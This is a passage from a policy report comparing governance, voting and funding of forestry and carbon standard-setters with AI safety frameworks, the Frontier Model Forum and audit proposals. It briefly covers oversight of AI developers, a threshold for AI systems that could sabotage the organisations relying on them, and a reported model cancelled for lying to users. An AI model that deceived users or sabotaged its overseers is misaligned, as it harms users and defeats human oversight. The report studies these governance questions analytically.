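Abbott supports the premise that founders want different things, writing that self-regulatory business standards are typically less demanding than those of civil society groups. But firms will adopt NGO standards only if they benefit enough, and he thinks other groups struggle to organise an effective scheme without business. An NGO coalition therefore cannot make its rules as strict as it likes and still expect many firms to follow them.

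Critics of the argument mostly dispute its premise that early choices last, and they have good examples. In 2008 PEFC hired consultants for a governance review, and afterwards it opened membership to international stakeholders, a category that includes associations and companies. By 2019 it had 30 of these alongside 51 national members. PEFC claims that the reform "changed the very nature" of the organisation. Verra changed even more. Its founders planned a common minimum standard that Gold Standard and others could build on, and many of them expected governments to make it unnecessary within ten or twenty years. Instead, Verra became the largest issuer of voluntary credits and a competitor to Gold Standard. The FMF's launch objectives included supporting AI applications for problems such as climate change and cancer detection, but its three current mandates do not.

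In each case, though, the founders' decision-making arrangements outlasted their plans. PEFC's national members still needed the support of forest owners after 2008. Verra says it kept the two-thirds rule, and three men from its early years, Kenber, Ken Newcombe and Marc Stuart, were still on the board when it wrote its history in about 2023. The FMF rewrote its definition of a frontier model, but only developers can join under either version. So the premise holds better in a narrower form, that founders have a more lasting influence on who must agree to a change than on what the body does.

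Timing is one of two other possible explanations for the same pattern. Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, argues that newer private standard-setters rely less on claims to be democratic than older ones did. The FMF was founded thirty years after FSC, so its narrow membership may partly reflect when it was founded as well as who founded it. FSC and PEFC make a fairer comparison because they regulate the same industry and were founded only six years apart. Gold Standard and Verra were founded even closer together.

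The other explanation is that people who already want strict rules set up strict bodies, and the label "NGO" may merely reflect what they wanted. Labels can also hide how much the people overlapped. Kenber worked on both carbon standards. To develop Verra's, IETA chose Edwin Aalders, a forester who had earlier helped to set up FSC while working for SGS, a testing and certification company. If individuals' views explained how a body turned out, Verra should resemble FSC and Gold Standard more than its reputation suggests. Separating these explanations takes statistical comparisons of many more schemes, since five cases are too few to control for period, industry and personnel.

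## First-, second- and third-party standards, and where AI safety frameworks fall

A body's founders write its first rules, but other people may check whether firms follow them. "Third-party" can describe the rule-writers or the checkers, so a company could truthfully advertise a third-party audit of rules it wrote for itself.

### Two meanings of "party"

Gereffi, Garcia-Johnson and Sasser (2001), in *The NGO-Industrial Complex*, grouped certification schemes by who set the rules. In a first-party scheme, a single company writes its own rules and reports on how well it follows them. In a second-party scheme, an industry association writes a code for its members. In a third-party scheme, an outside group, often an NGO, sets the rules. Governments and international agencies make up a fourth category.

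Auditors use the same numbers for something else. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and auditing, classifies checks by who carries them out, whoever wrote the rules:

- A first-party check is one that a firm makes on itself or its own product.
- A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer auditing a supplier.
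- A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the firm and has no user's interest in the product.

So a second-party standard comes from an industry's own association, but a second-party check comes from its customers, who often want the opposite.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the firm's behalf and under its control. Regulators that protect consumers count as second parties because they represent users, so a government institute that tests AI models would probably be a second-party checker, though most people would call it independent.

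Standards organisations try to keep writing and checking apart. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a "neutrality principle" for technical standards, under which writers must word requirements so that the maker, a buyer or an independent body could check them. ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others, according to its *Conformity assessment* page. The grid below therefore sorts standards by who writes them and who checks compliance, using the bodies this report compares, or a general example where none of them fits.

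| Who writes the rules | The firm checks itself | A customer or regulator checks | An independent body checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Most of a developer safety framework | A buyer tests a supplier's own promises | Outside reviews of Anthropic's framework |
| An industry association | FMF guidance | A buyer audits suppliers against a trade code | PEFC, close to the row below |
| A body that the firms do not control | A firm claims to meet a public standard without a certificate | A retailer audits suppliers against a public standard | FSC, Gold Standard, Verra |
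| A government | A firm reports its own compliance with a law | A state inspection | A private audit against legal requirements |

FSC and Gold Standard are easy to classify because companies take part in both but control the rules of neither. ISO/IEC calls a firm that follows a scheme's rules a member if it helps write them and a participant if it doesn't. FSC has far more certificates than members, so most certified firms must be participants. The FMF has only members in this sense, since the companies that follow its guidance also shape it.

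Verra is in the third row on the assumption that only its project developers count as regulated firms. If buyers and auditors count too, businesses may well have had enough votes to control the rules, and Verra would move up a row.

PEFC is a borderline case because its national systems need the support of the forest owners who must follow the rules, though the owners do not write every rule. Both PEFC and FSC use outside auditors, so the schemes differ in who controls the rules.

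The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) publishes guidance on topics such as capability thresholds, safety tests and third-party assessments. A May 2025 brief described an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities may call for more tests or stronger safeguards. Another brief proposed three tiers for biological test results, which would be public, shared with trusted experts or kept private. The FMF does not audit its members, so each one checks itself.

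### How a developer safety framework works

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the process starts with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research.

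A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new weapon.

The research threshold has two alternative conditions. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is that AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient:

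normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress
double the rate: two normal years in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

The next step is to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, arguing that the most accurate tests change too often. Its staff now collect evidence, including internal and external test results, and assess it in a Risk Report every three to six months. A new public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors needs its own analysis when it comes out.

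Anthropic lists the safeguards that crossing a threshold requires in two columns, one for what it will do itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The columns nearly match at the lower weapons threshold, where Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, access controls and security measures at least as strong as those it has. At the higher threshold, its recommendation for the industry would probably require security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, while Anthropic itself plans to extend its present level of protection to more kinds of use and share warnings and policy advice with governments.

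The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

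The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, and outsiders have no vote. Anthropic publishes the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have worked in much the same way. OpenAI's April 2025 version set High and Critical capability levels in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Models at the High level needed safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also needed them during development. An internal advisory group made recommendations to the company's leaders, who made the decisions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version defined "critical capability levels" and used early-warning tests to spot models approaching one. Before releasing a model that had reached such a level, the company had to write a safety case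 arguing that the remaining risk was acceptable, and an internal governance body had to approve it. Both companies wrote their own thresholds and could change them.

### What Anthropic's pledge to pause was worth

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

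Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused development to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

It still promises to delay development and deployment, as needed, in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, the ones that cross the research threshold:

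- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

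Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In such a race, Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning and its view of the competition, but does not promise to wait. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this adds no obligation because it already had that freedom.

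Anthropic's argument is serious, because a lone pause could achieve little. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Conditional promises could solve this problem if each developer could see what the others were doing. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its conditions applies. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

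The old pledge was therefore weaker than it looked, because the company could withdraw it before it became burdensome. No one has shown that Anthropic broke its rules in February; it changed them publicly, through its own procedure. The rules that still bind the company are mostly procedural. They require it to publish reports, record changes to the policy and let employees report breaches anonymously.

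Anthropic also changed how the policy describes safeguards. *Harnessing Consumer Power* (Parikh 2011, first published in 2004) distinguishes performance-based standards, which set a benchmark for results, from systems-based ones, which require a management process but no minimum result. Two firms that meet the same systems-based standard can have very different records. Earlier versions of the RSP listed specific controls for each safety level. For future models, Anthropic now asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and it admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as one. This moves the policy closer to a systems-based standard, which is harder for an outsider to check.

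In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the short deadline had rushed its testers and lowered the quality of the tests, which may well be right. But when a firm writes, breaks and then rewrites a rule, outsiders have only the firm's word that the change was an improvement.

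### Outside reviewers, embedded evaluators and rivals

Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy. This is a third-party check of a first-party standard, in the top right of the grid. The reviewer can find that Anthropic skipped a step, but has no mandate to judge whether the steps were strong enough.

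External review of Risk Reports goes further, because reviewers comment on the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, the level of risk and what Anthropic withheld from the public version. Anthropic picks the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they must have no financial interest in the company. They may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details. The review produces published commentary but no pass-or-fail decision, so it is a weaker check than an FSC audit, which can deny a forest its certificate.

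Anthropic must hold such a review when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out too much for outside researchers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic has changed what counts as "highly capable" twice in 2026 by revising the research threshold. Under the July revision, steady or slowing AI progress does not meet the doubling condition, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason is that steady progress gives no sign of the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. Still, Anthropic writes the definition that determines when external review becomes compulsory and when the remaining promises to delay apply.

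In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more demanding proposal. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he called for third-party evaluators with permanent access to AI companies to verify their safety measures. These evaluators could see what happens between reports and would not have to rely on a document the company had prepared. The safety measures would still be the company's own, and only the verification would be done by a third party.

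Whether these evaluators would count as third parties depends on their contracts. If the company can dismiss them, choose what they see or block what they publish, they are closer to the consultant in the ISO/IEC definition, whose checks remain first-party. Working inside a company for years could also lead them to think like its staff, which is the honest capture that John Kay describes. Rotating them and paying them from outside the company would reduce both problems.

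Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also been negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. A rival has the expertise to do this, and it appears to meet the ISO/IEC definition of a third party because it is independent of the company and need not be a user of the product. But ISO/IEC defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the result, and a competitor has a motive to find faults. Two companies that test each other also have a motive to go easy, since each will be tested by the other. Access to commercial models would also reveal little about models used only internally.

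Government testers have neither problem, but in Britain they need the company's consent, so a company can choose its checker or have none. Fladgate reports that Anthropic did not submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI safety institute for testing before release, a first for a major model. Most leading developers, including Anthropic, had volunteered their models over the previous two years.

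### Audits required by law

Legislation can take that choice away, and state lawmakers have taken up the subject with Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 laws on auditors and verification. An audit law's effect depends on which text the auditor must use. If auditors check whether a company followed its own framework, the framework stays in the grid's top row and only the checker changes. If the law lists the required tests and safeguards, the state becomes the writer and the framework moves to the bottom row. A law that only sets qualifications for auditors does neither, but it provides accreditation, as Assurance Services International does for FSC.

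Compulsory audits of self-written rules could lead companies to promise less, unless the law also set a minimum. If a developer promised six weeks of testing for each model and did only five, its auditor would have to report a breach. A competitor that promised "appropriate testing" and spent one week on it might well pass.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, partly addresses this. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The company still writes the rules, but it is legally required to follow them until it changes them. This does not make the whole RSP law, since Anthropic covers the statute's own definitions and thresholds in separate compliance documents.

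California may go further. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend within two months how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Fladgate. The order is also meant to speed up independent oversight of AI companies.

### The case for letting firms write their own rules

First-party standards can change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of those revisions fixed defects, such as wording that readers could have taken to mean either a doubling of AI progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. By contrast, FSC's members meet in a General Assembly every three years, a cycle that would be too slow for models that improve every few months.

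Developers also know things outsiders do not, because they see a model's abilities first and know how their safeguards fail. Their experiments can feed into wider rules. The FMF's briefs on frameworks draw on its members' experience, and Parikh notes that private organic food labels proliferated in the United States before national certification. Self-written rules can also stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own tests found the model adept at lying to users, and its head of safety systems said the model had not quite met the bar. Fladgate calls this a rare instance of a developer halting a release over safety.

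Speed and expertise are better reasons to let developers draft rules than to let them judge their own compliance, because a company can write a technical standard quickly and still let an outsider check it. Speed also has a drawback, since outsiders cannot rely for long on a rule that a company can change in weeks. Parikh describes how diamond companies facing possible boycotts began to guarantee that their stones came from conflict-free countries, although experts said the guarantees could not establish a stone's origin. At the same time, the industry was lobbying against a stricter certification bill. Not all AI developers are doing the same, and Anthropic's policy explicitly calls for outside governance, but the diamond case shows that a self-written standard can help an industry avoid a stricter one.

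Customers also cannot easily compare developers that each define danger in their own way. One of Amodei's September proposals was that the leading companies coordinate on common safety standards. The industry, one row down the grid, would then write the standards instead of each firm. He asked for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow this. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that the public could see this as "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to keep competitors out.

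## Votes and board seats: how much say civil society has

If the leading AI companies coordinated on safety standards, as Amodei proposed, people outside those companies would want a say in the result. Civil society means groups that are neither firms nor governments, such as environmental organisations, trade unions, Indigenous organisations and charities. A standard-setter can involve them to four different degrees:

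- It can consult a group, which may comment on a draft. The body can ignore the comment.
- It can give the group a seat, so that a representative attends meetings, hears the arguments and speaks. Some seats carry no vote, such as those of the technical advisers whom FSC's board may appoint.
- It can give the group a vote, though the other voters may still outnumber it.
- It can give the group a veto, so that nothing passes without the group's consent.

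An environmental group with a veto can stop a strict standard from being loosened, but to tighten a lax one it also needs enough votes to pass the change. Firms with a veto can likewise stop a lax standard from being tightened, but they cannot loosen a strict one on their own.

### FSC's three chambers

FSC groups its members by type of interest into environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber holds a fixed third of the total vote under the statutes that FSC (2026) published after its October 2025 assembly. The environmental and social chambers admit only individuals and non-profit organisations.

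FSC's economic chamber includes logging companies, paper makers and retailers, but also consultants, trade associations, government-owned bodies and commercially run Indigenous or community enterprises. Certification bodies are members too, so the firms that audit forests for FSC vote on the rules for auditing.

Each chamber has a northern and a southern sub-chamber, with half of the chamber's vote each. The board sorts countries using an international classification, such as the World Bank's. Within a sub-chamber, all the individual members together can hold at most 10 per cent of the vote, and FSC gives organisations the other 90 per cent. Members of the same type in the same sub-chamber count equally. The weight of one member is therefore:

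organisation's weight = 1/3 × 1/2 × 0.9 ÷ number of organisations in its sub-chamber

individual's weight = 1/3 × 1/2 × 0.1 ÷ number of individuals in their sub-chamber

Suppose the southern social sub-chamber has 30 organisations and 20 individuals. Each organisation would have 0.5 per cent of FSC's total vote, and each individual about 0.08 per cent. If the northern economic sub-chamber has 300 organisations, each would have 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the weight of a southern social organisation. A company's size does not affect its vote, so a global furniture chain has the same vote as a small sawmill in its sub-chamber. New members dilute only the votes of their own sub-chamber, so companies cannot increase their combined share of the vote by signing up more companies.

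Members of one chamber could gain influence by getting friendly groups into another, so the admission rules matter. An applicant needs letters of support from two members, at least one of whom should come from the chamber it wants to join. The board decides which chamber the applicant belongs in, and existing members have six months to object.

To pass, a motion needs members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber to take part, more than half of the votes in each chamber to be in favour, and two-thirds of the votes overall to be in favour. Abstentions count towards turnout but not towards the result. FSC calls this consensus, and its *Voting at the GA 2025* defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition. Under these rules, a motion can have consensus even if 49 per cent of one chamber voted against it. A motion can also fail with a majority in every chamber. If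 60 per cent of the votes in each chamber are in favour, for example, the overall share is 60 per cent, which is less than two-thirds.

### A vote among 1,000 members

Suppose FSC had 1,000 members, of whom 500 were firms in the economic chamber, 300 were environmental groups and 200 were social groups. Suppose also, for simplicity, that northern and southern members of each chamber split their votes in the same proportions, as do organisations and individuals. The members vote on two motions, one to let auditors visit forests less often and the other to introduce surprise audits.

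| Votes in favour | Economic (500) | Environmental (300) | Social (200) | By head count | Weighted by chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer audits | 450 (90%) | 60 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 550 (55%) | 43% |
| Surprise audits | 150 (30%) | 285 (95%) | 190 (95%) | 625 (62.5%) | 73% |

Both motions would pass on a simple head count, but they fail under FSC's rules, so forest audits continue as before. The motion for fewer audits loses in two chambers and falls far short of two-thirds overall. The motion for surprise audits comfortably clears two-thirds overall, but the economic chamber rejects it.

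Half the votes in any one chamber can block a motion, because a tie is not a majority. If everyone votes, that is 250 firms, 150 environmental groups or 100 social groups. Low turnout can reduce these numbers a lot, since FSC calculates weights from the votes cast. If only 101 social members voted, just enough for a quorum, 51 of them could block a motion that the other 949 members supported or did not vote on.

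The split between North and South adds another way to block a motion. The northern members of a chamber hold exactly half of its vote, so they can defeat a motion by all opposing it, even if every southern member supports it. Southern members can do the same. Staying away is a weaker tactic because, although it can deprive a vote of its quorum, FSC then holds a second ballot by post or online that needs no quorum.

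An English edition of FSC's *Statutes*, with amendments up to 2014, gives each chamber four of the board's twelve seats, two for directors from the North and two for directors from the South. If the directors cannot agree, a decision needs at least seven votes in favour, including two from each chamber, so three directors from the same chamber can block it. Certification bodies, trade associations and government-owned bodies may vote in the assembly but not sit on the board.

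### The Bali votes of 2022

FSC's October 2022 assembly in Bali was a hard test of this design. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* argues that the design failed. Earthsight, an investigative NGO, has linked FSC-certified companies to illegal logging, and in 2021 it coordinated an open letter in which it and 33 other NGOs called for reform.

The most contested motion, number 37, concerned conversion, the clearing of natural forest for timber plantations. FSC had refused to certify plantations on land cleared after 1994. The motion moved the cut-off to 2020, so plantations that had replaced natural forest between those dates could become eligible. Pulp and paper companies had lobbied for such a change for years. Rainforest Action Network, which campaigned against the motion, said two Indonesian paper companies, APP and APRIL, had together cleared more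 than 2 million hectares of rainforest and could now regain FSC's label.

FSC's board proposed the motion, and by Earthsight's own figures it won large majorities in all three chambers, including 90 per cent of the vote in the environmental chamber, so industry did not impose it. FSC's official title for the motion presents it as changes required to implement a conversion policy. The argument for it was that companies outside the system had no reason to repair the damage they had done, whereas those that wanted a certificate could be made to compensate the people they had harmed.

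The change counts as capture if it moved FSC away from its purpose, and the members who are there to protect forests evidently thought it did not. Their vote is strong evidence, but Earthsight says that many of the environmental NGOs that founded FSC have since left, and groups that leave can no longer use the veto. Those that remain are more likely to accept a compromise with industry, so 90 per cent of the environmental chamber may be a much smaller share of the environmental movement.

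Earthsight is on firmer ground with three other motions, all of which failed:

| Motion | What it would have done, according to Earthsight | Economic chamber in favour | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Review the performance and culture of FSC's head office | 29% | 52% |
| 30 | Make it compulsory to trace volumes of certified wood | 46% | 74% |
| 54 | Require firms that advertise a chain-of-custody certificate to handle some certified wood | 26% | 69% |

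FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms that the three motions failed but gives no percentages. Its title for Motion 54 refers to motivating certified organisations to increase their share of certified products, which sounds like a larger demand than the one Earthsight describes.

Earthsight says that the economic chamber vetoed all three motions. This is true of Motions 30 and 54, which won more than two-thirds of the total vote and failed only because that chamber rejected them. But Motion 5 would have failed even with a bare majority in the economic chamber, which would have raised its total to about 59 per cent, still short of two-thirds. Support among environmental and social members averaged only about 64 per cent, so the motion needed much more support across all the chambers.

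Motion 30, which would have made tracing compulsory, came closest to passing. It would have passed if little more than 4 per cent of the economic chamber's vote, or about 1.4 per cent of the whole assembly's, had shifted in its favour. Nine out of ten environmental members supported it and, judging from the figures, so did about 86 per cent of social members.

The NGOs also had a veto. In Bali, the social and environmental chambers blocked Motion 34, which 73 per cent of the economic chamber supported. The motion would have changed the process and grounds for expelling a member, and Earthsight believed that FSC could have used it against the NGOs that had signed the open letter. Unlike the 2014 edition, the present statutes let FSC expel a member for a proven breach of its code of conduct. But if the member contests the expulsion, the General Assembly decides, and an ordinary motion there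 needs a majority in every chamber. An outspoken environmental group can therefore stay unless most of the voting power in its own chamber supports expelling it.

### Is an equal vote equal power?

Moog, Spicer and Böhm gave the best-known critique of this model in *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (2015), seven years before Bali. They followed FSC through its first two decades and found that it had got different sectors to write forestry standards together, but they argued that it had failed to transform commercial forestry or stem tropical deforestation. They blamed market forces and the gap in resources between NGOs and companies. NGOs that cannot get what they came for have to decide whether to stay, and some leave, which undermines the organisation's legitimacy.

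FSC's procedures show how resources can matter even when votes are equal. For the October 2025 assembly, members had to submit motions by 31 January. Months of negotiation followed, and the rules of procedure (FSC, 2025) let each chamber pick only one motion for amendment during the assembly week. An amendment request needed signatures from ten members of each chamber who were attending in person. A small NGO can vote in a few minutes, but it may have nobody free to follow some forty motions for nine months, or to fly to Panama and collect signatures, while a trade association can pay someone to do this work almost full time.

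FSC tries to narrow the gap by letting members vote online and apply for travel money if they cannot afford to attend, with priority for the South. Members can also appoint another member to vote for them. One member may carry the votes of up to five organisations and any number of individuals, from any chamber. This helps absent NGOs, but it also means that a company employee can cast an NGO's vote if the NGO agrees.

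FSC's rules bind only owners who apply for a certificate, and those who clear forest for cattle or soy have no reason to apply, so no voting system could have made FSC stop tropical deforestation. The richer side also did not always get its way in Bali. Companies lost the vote on expulsions, and the change they had wanted most, on conversion, passed with more than enough support from environmental groups. The critique is most convincing on what FSC fails to adopt, because a narrow majority of one chamber could stop a reform that three-quarters of the assembly wanted.

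Winning a vote may also change little. In 2017 members passed Motion 61, which committed FSC to look into threats to the integrity of its system, including the way forest owners pay their own auditors. FSC commissioned a report, which recommended further research. According to Earthsight, at the 2021 virtual assembly FSC cited fears of higher costs and poor uptake, and the discussion ended there. The statutes forbid the board to alter a passed motion but require only that the board carry it out within a reasonable time.

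### Panama, 2025

Tracing came back at the next assembly, in Panama City, where it was one of the most debated topics, according to FSC's *Voices from the General Assembly*. The failed Bali motion had called for the "implementation" of a volume tracking system across FSC, while the motion that passed in Panama called for a "roadmap" to one. The economic chamber's 2022 veto had led, three years later, to a compromise in which the companies accepted the idea of a tracking system and the NGOs gave up, at least for now, on making it compulsory. Whether that was a good bargain for the NGOs depends on whether a compulsory system follows.

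Three other proposals to tighten the system appear in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* but not among the 16 motions that FSC announced as passed. They covered the integrity of certification, the expertise and accountability of auditors, and the remedy framework, the process through which companies that FSC has cut ties with must make up for past harm. The public list does not show how each chamber voted, and only FSC members can see the full details of motions. An outsider cannot tell from the list whether companies blocked these motions, NGOs were divided, or the wording was poor.

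The remedy framework matters for judging the conversion vote because repairing past damage was the main argument for letting the plantation companies back in. The framework requires an assessment of the harm, talks with the people affected, and verified restoration or compensation. The environmental chamber had backed the change in 2022 in the hope of such remedy, but Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that also audits forests, reported from Panama that 5,000 people in Sumatra and Kalimantan were still waiting for it.

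Members also considered changing the voting system. Motion 1 would have adjusted the shares of individuals and organisations, and Motion 5 would have created a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. At present, Indigenous organisations join whichever chamber fits their main purpose, so a community timber business votes alongside multinational paper companies and an Indigenous rights group votes with trade unions. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) contains a draft exception that would let members submit a new version of Motion 5 during the week, when the rules otherwise barred new motions. Neither motion is on the list of those that passed. Four equal chambers would have cut each existing chamber's share of the vote from a third to a quarter. If each also kept the right to reject a motion, there would have been four vetoes instead of three, making reforms such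 as compulsory tracing harder to pass.

### PEFC, Gold Standard and Verra

None of the other three sustainability bodies sorts its members into chambers as FSC does. In PEFC, civil society takes part mainly through the national members, which depend on forest owners' support. Environmental groups can also join as international stakeholders, but in 2019 these stakeholders made up only 37 per cent of the membership by head count, and they were a mixture of associations and companies. Other members can therefore outvote the civil society groups in PEFC.

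Gold Standard has no assembly of that kind because it is a Swiss foundation, and foundations have no legal members. Its board therefore matters more. Half the board seats are reserved for nominees of its NGO supporters. If the board decides by simple majority, these directors can block any decision by voting together. But a director nominated by WWF need not vote as WWF would. The veto also covers only board decisions, while the technical committee approves methodologies, so an NGO worried about generous baselines would have to win its argument there.

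Verra's board is appointed rather than elected by an outside membership. People from NGOs have served on it from the beginning, but no group of NGOs has the right to choose them, whereas Gold Standard's supporters do have that right. The 25 per cent cap per sector, which Verra says its board inherited from the steering committee, prevents NGOs from blocking anything alone. NGOs outside the board can comment on drafts, like anyone else.

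| Body | Civil society's formal place | Can it block a change alone? |
|---|---|---|
| FSC | Two of three chambers | Yes, either chamber can, and so can the economic chamber |
| PEFC | National systems and some international stakeholders | Unlikely, as it is a minority of members |
| Gold Standard | NGO supporters fill at least half of the board | Yes, if the board decides by majority and the nominees agree |
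| Verra | Some appointed directors | No, if the 25 per cent limit holds |
| FMF | None | No |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The FMF has one class of voting members, according to its tax return for the year to June 2024, which is available on Siviq, a website that republishes American non-profits' filings. These members "have the exclusive right to appoint members", and each may name one director. The quoted phrase could refer to admitting companies or to filling the board, but either way the companies choose. The FMF also reported that none of the board's decisions need approval from members or anyone else outside the board.

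According to the same return, four of the FMF's five voting directors were independent. On the tax form, this means roughly that a director receives no pay from the organisation and has no business dealings with it, so the four member companies' representatives qualified. The fifth director, apparently the executive director, Chris Meserole, did not work for a member company but failed the test because the FMF paid him a salary.

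The annual report for 2024 and 2025 names six directors, one from each of the six members. All are employees of those companies, and four have global affairs, policy or public affairs in their job titles. Having one director per company at least prevents the largest from dominating, since Google has no more votes than Anthropic. FSC applies the same equality within a sub-chamber, but it also has other chambers to balance the vote, and this board has no equivalent.

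Biosafety experts from outside the member companies have joined an FMF working group in a consultative role. The group met every two months and informed the FMF's guidance on biological risks. Philanthropic foundations have helped to pay for its research fund without getting a director on the FMF's board.

In July 2023 the four founding companies of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) promised an advisory board to help guide its strategy and priorities. The board would also have been a form of consultation, since advisers can warn but cannot vote. The FMF's annual report describes its mission, members, directors and programmes but does not mention an advisory board, which suggests that the directors now guide strategy and priorities without one.

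There are reasons for leaving outsiders off the FMF's board. The FMF cannot make its members do anything, so a vote there matters less than a vote in FSC. Its members also share information about weaknesses in their models, which they may be unwilling to do in front of campaign groups' staff. And it is harder to say who should represent the public on AI than on forests, where unions, Indigenous communities and conservation groups had been involved in the dispute for years. The need for secrecy is a good reason to close some meetings, but it does not explain why outsiders should have no vote on published guidance.

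One or two outside directors would have little power on the FMF's board. If two joined the present six directors, they would have a quarter of the votes, too few to block a decision under either a simple-majority or a two-thirds rule. Four would have 40 per cent, enough to block a decision under a two-thirds rule. Under Gold Standard's rule, the FMF would need six outside directors.

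## Funding: who pays each body, and what it gains from saying yes

Six outside directors could block the FMF's member companies in a vote, but the companies would still pay its bills. A body that lives on money from the firms it deals with has a reason to keep them happy, whatever its voting rules. The strength of that reason depends on the kind of income:

- A fee per unit. Carbon programmes charge for each credit, so a project with twice as many credits pays twice as much.
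- A fee scaled to turnover. A large furniture maker pays more than a small one for the same certificate. FSC charges factories and traders on this basis, and the auditing firms pass the money on.
- Flat dues. Each member pays a set amount, however much or little it does.
- Grants. A foundation, government or company pays for the work without needing a certificate in return.

For a body that charges per unit:

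income = (fee per unit × units approved) + fixed income

Fixed income includes dues, grants, interest, and any charge that an applicant pays whatever the outcome. When the body turns an applicant away, it loses:

cost of refusal = (fee per unit × the applicant's units) + later fees from that applicant − the cost of serving it

A body that lived entirely on grants could refuse every applicant without losing a dollar, though it would have donors to please instead.

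### A project with a million credits

Both carbon programmes publish their fees. Verra (2026) last updated its schedule in July, and the rates in Gold Standard's *Fee Schedule* (2025) took effect in December 2024.

| Charge | Verra | Gold Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Registry account | $750 to open, then $750 a year | $1,000 a year |
| Listing | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Review of the project's plan | $3,750 | $2,500 |
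| Review of its results | $2,500, plus $2,500 credited against the levy | $2,000 |
| Issuing credits | $0.23 per tonne claimed | $0.25 per credit, or $0.15 plus 2% of the credits |
| Each transfer or retirement | $0.02 per credit | $0.02 per credit |

Suppose a project claims one million tonnes, after setting aside its contribution to the buffer pool. It opens one account, goes through each review once within a year, and pays Gold Standard in cash. The staff who review the project's results can approve the claim, cut it in half or refuse it.

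| Outcome | Verra's income | Gold Standard's income |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | $239,250 | $256,500 |
| Approval of half the credits | $239,250 | $131,500 |
| Refusal | $11,750 | $6,500 |

Verra loses $227,500 by refusing, and Gold Standard loses $250,000. Both have done most of the work by then, so refusing saves them little. They also lose up to $40,000 in later charges if each credit would have changed hands once before being retired.

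Verra loses almost no income when it approves only half the tonnes a developer claims, because it recently changed its fee rule. Until the end of 2024 it charged 20 cents for each tonne it approved, so every tonne its reviewers rejected reduced its income. For requests since January 2025 it has charged for the tonnes claimed. It does this by multiplying the levy on each credit by an "adjustment factor", which is the claimed tonnes divided by the approved tonnes. If Verra approves half the claim, the factor is two, so the developer pays 46 cents per credit instead of 23.

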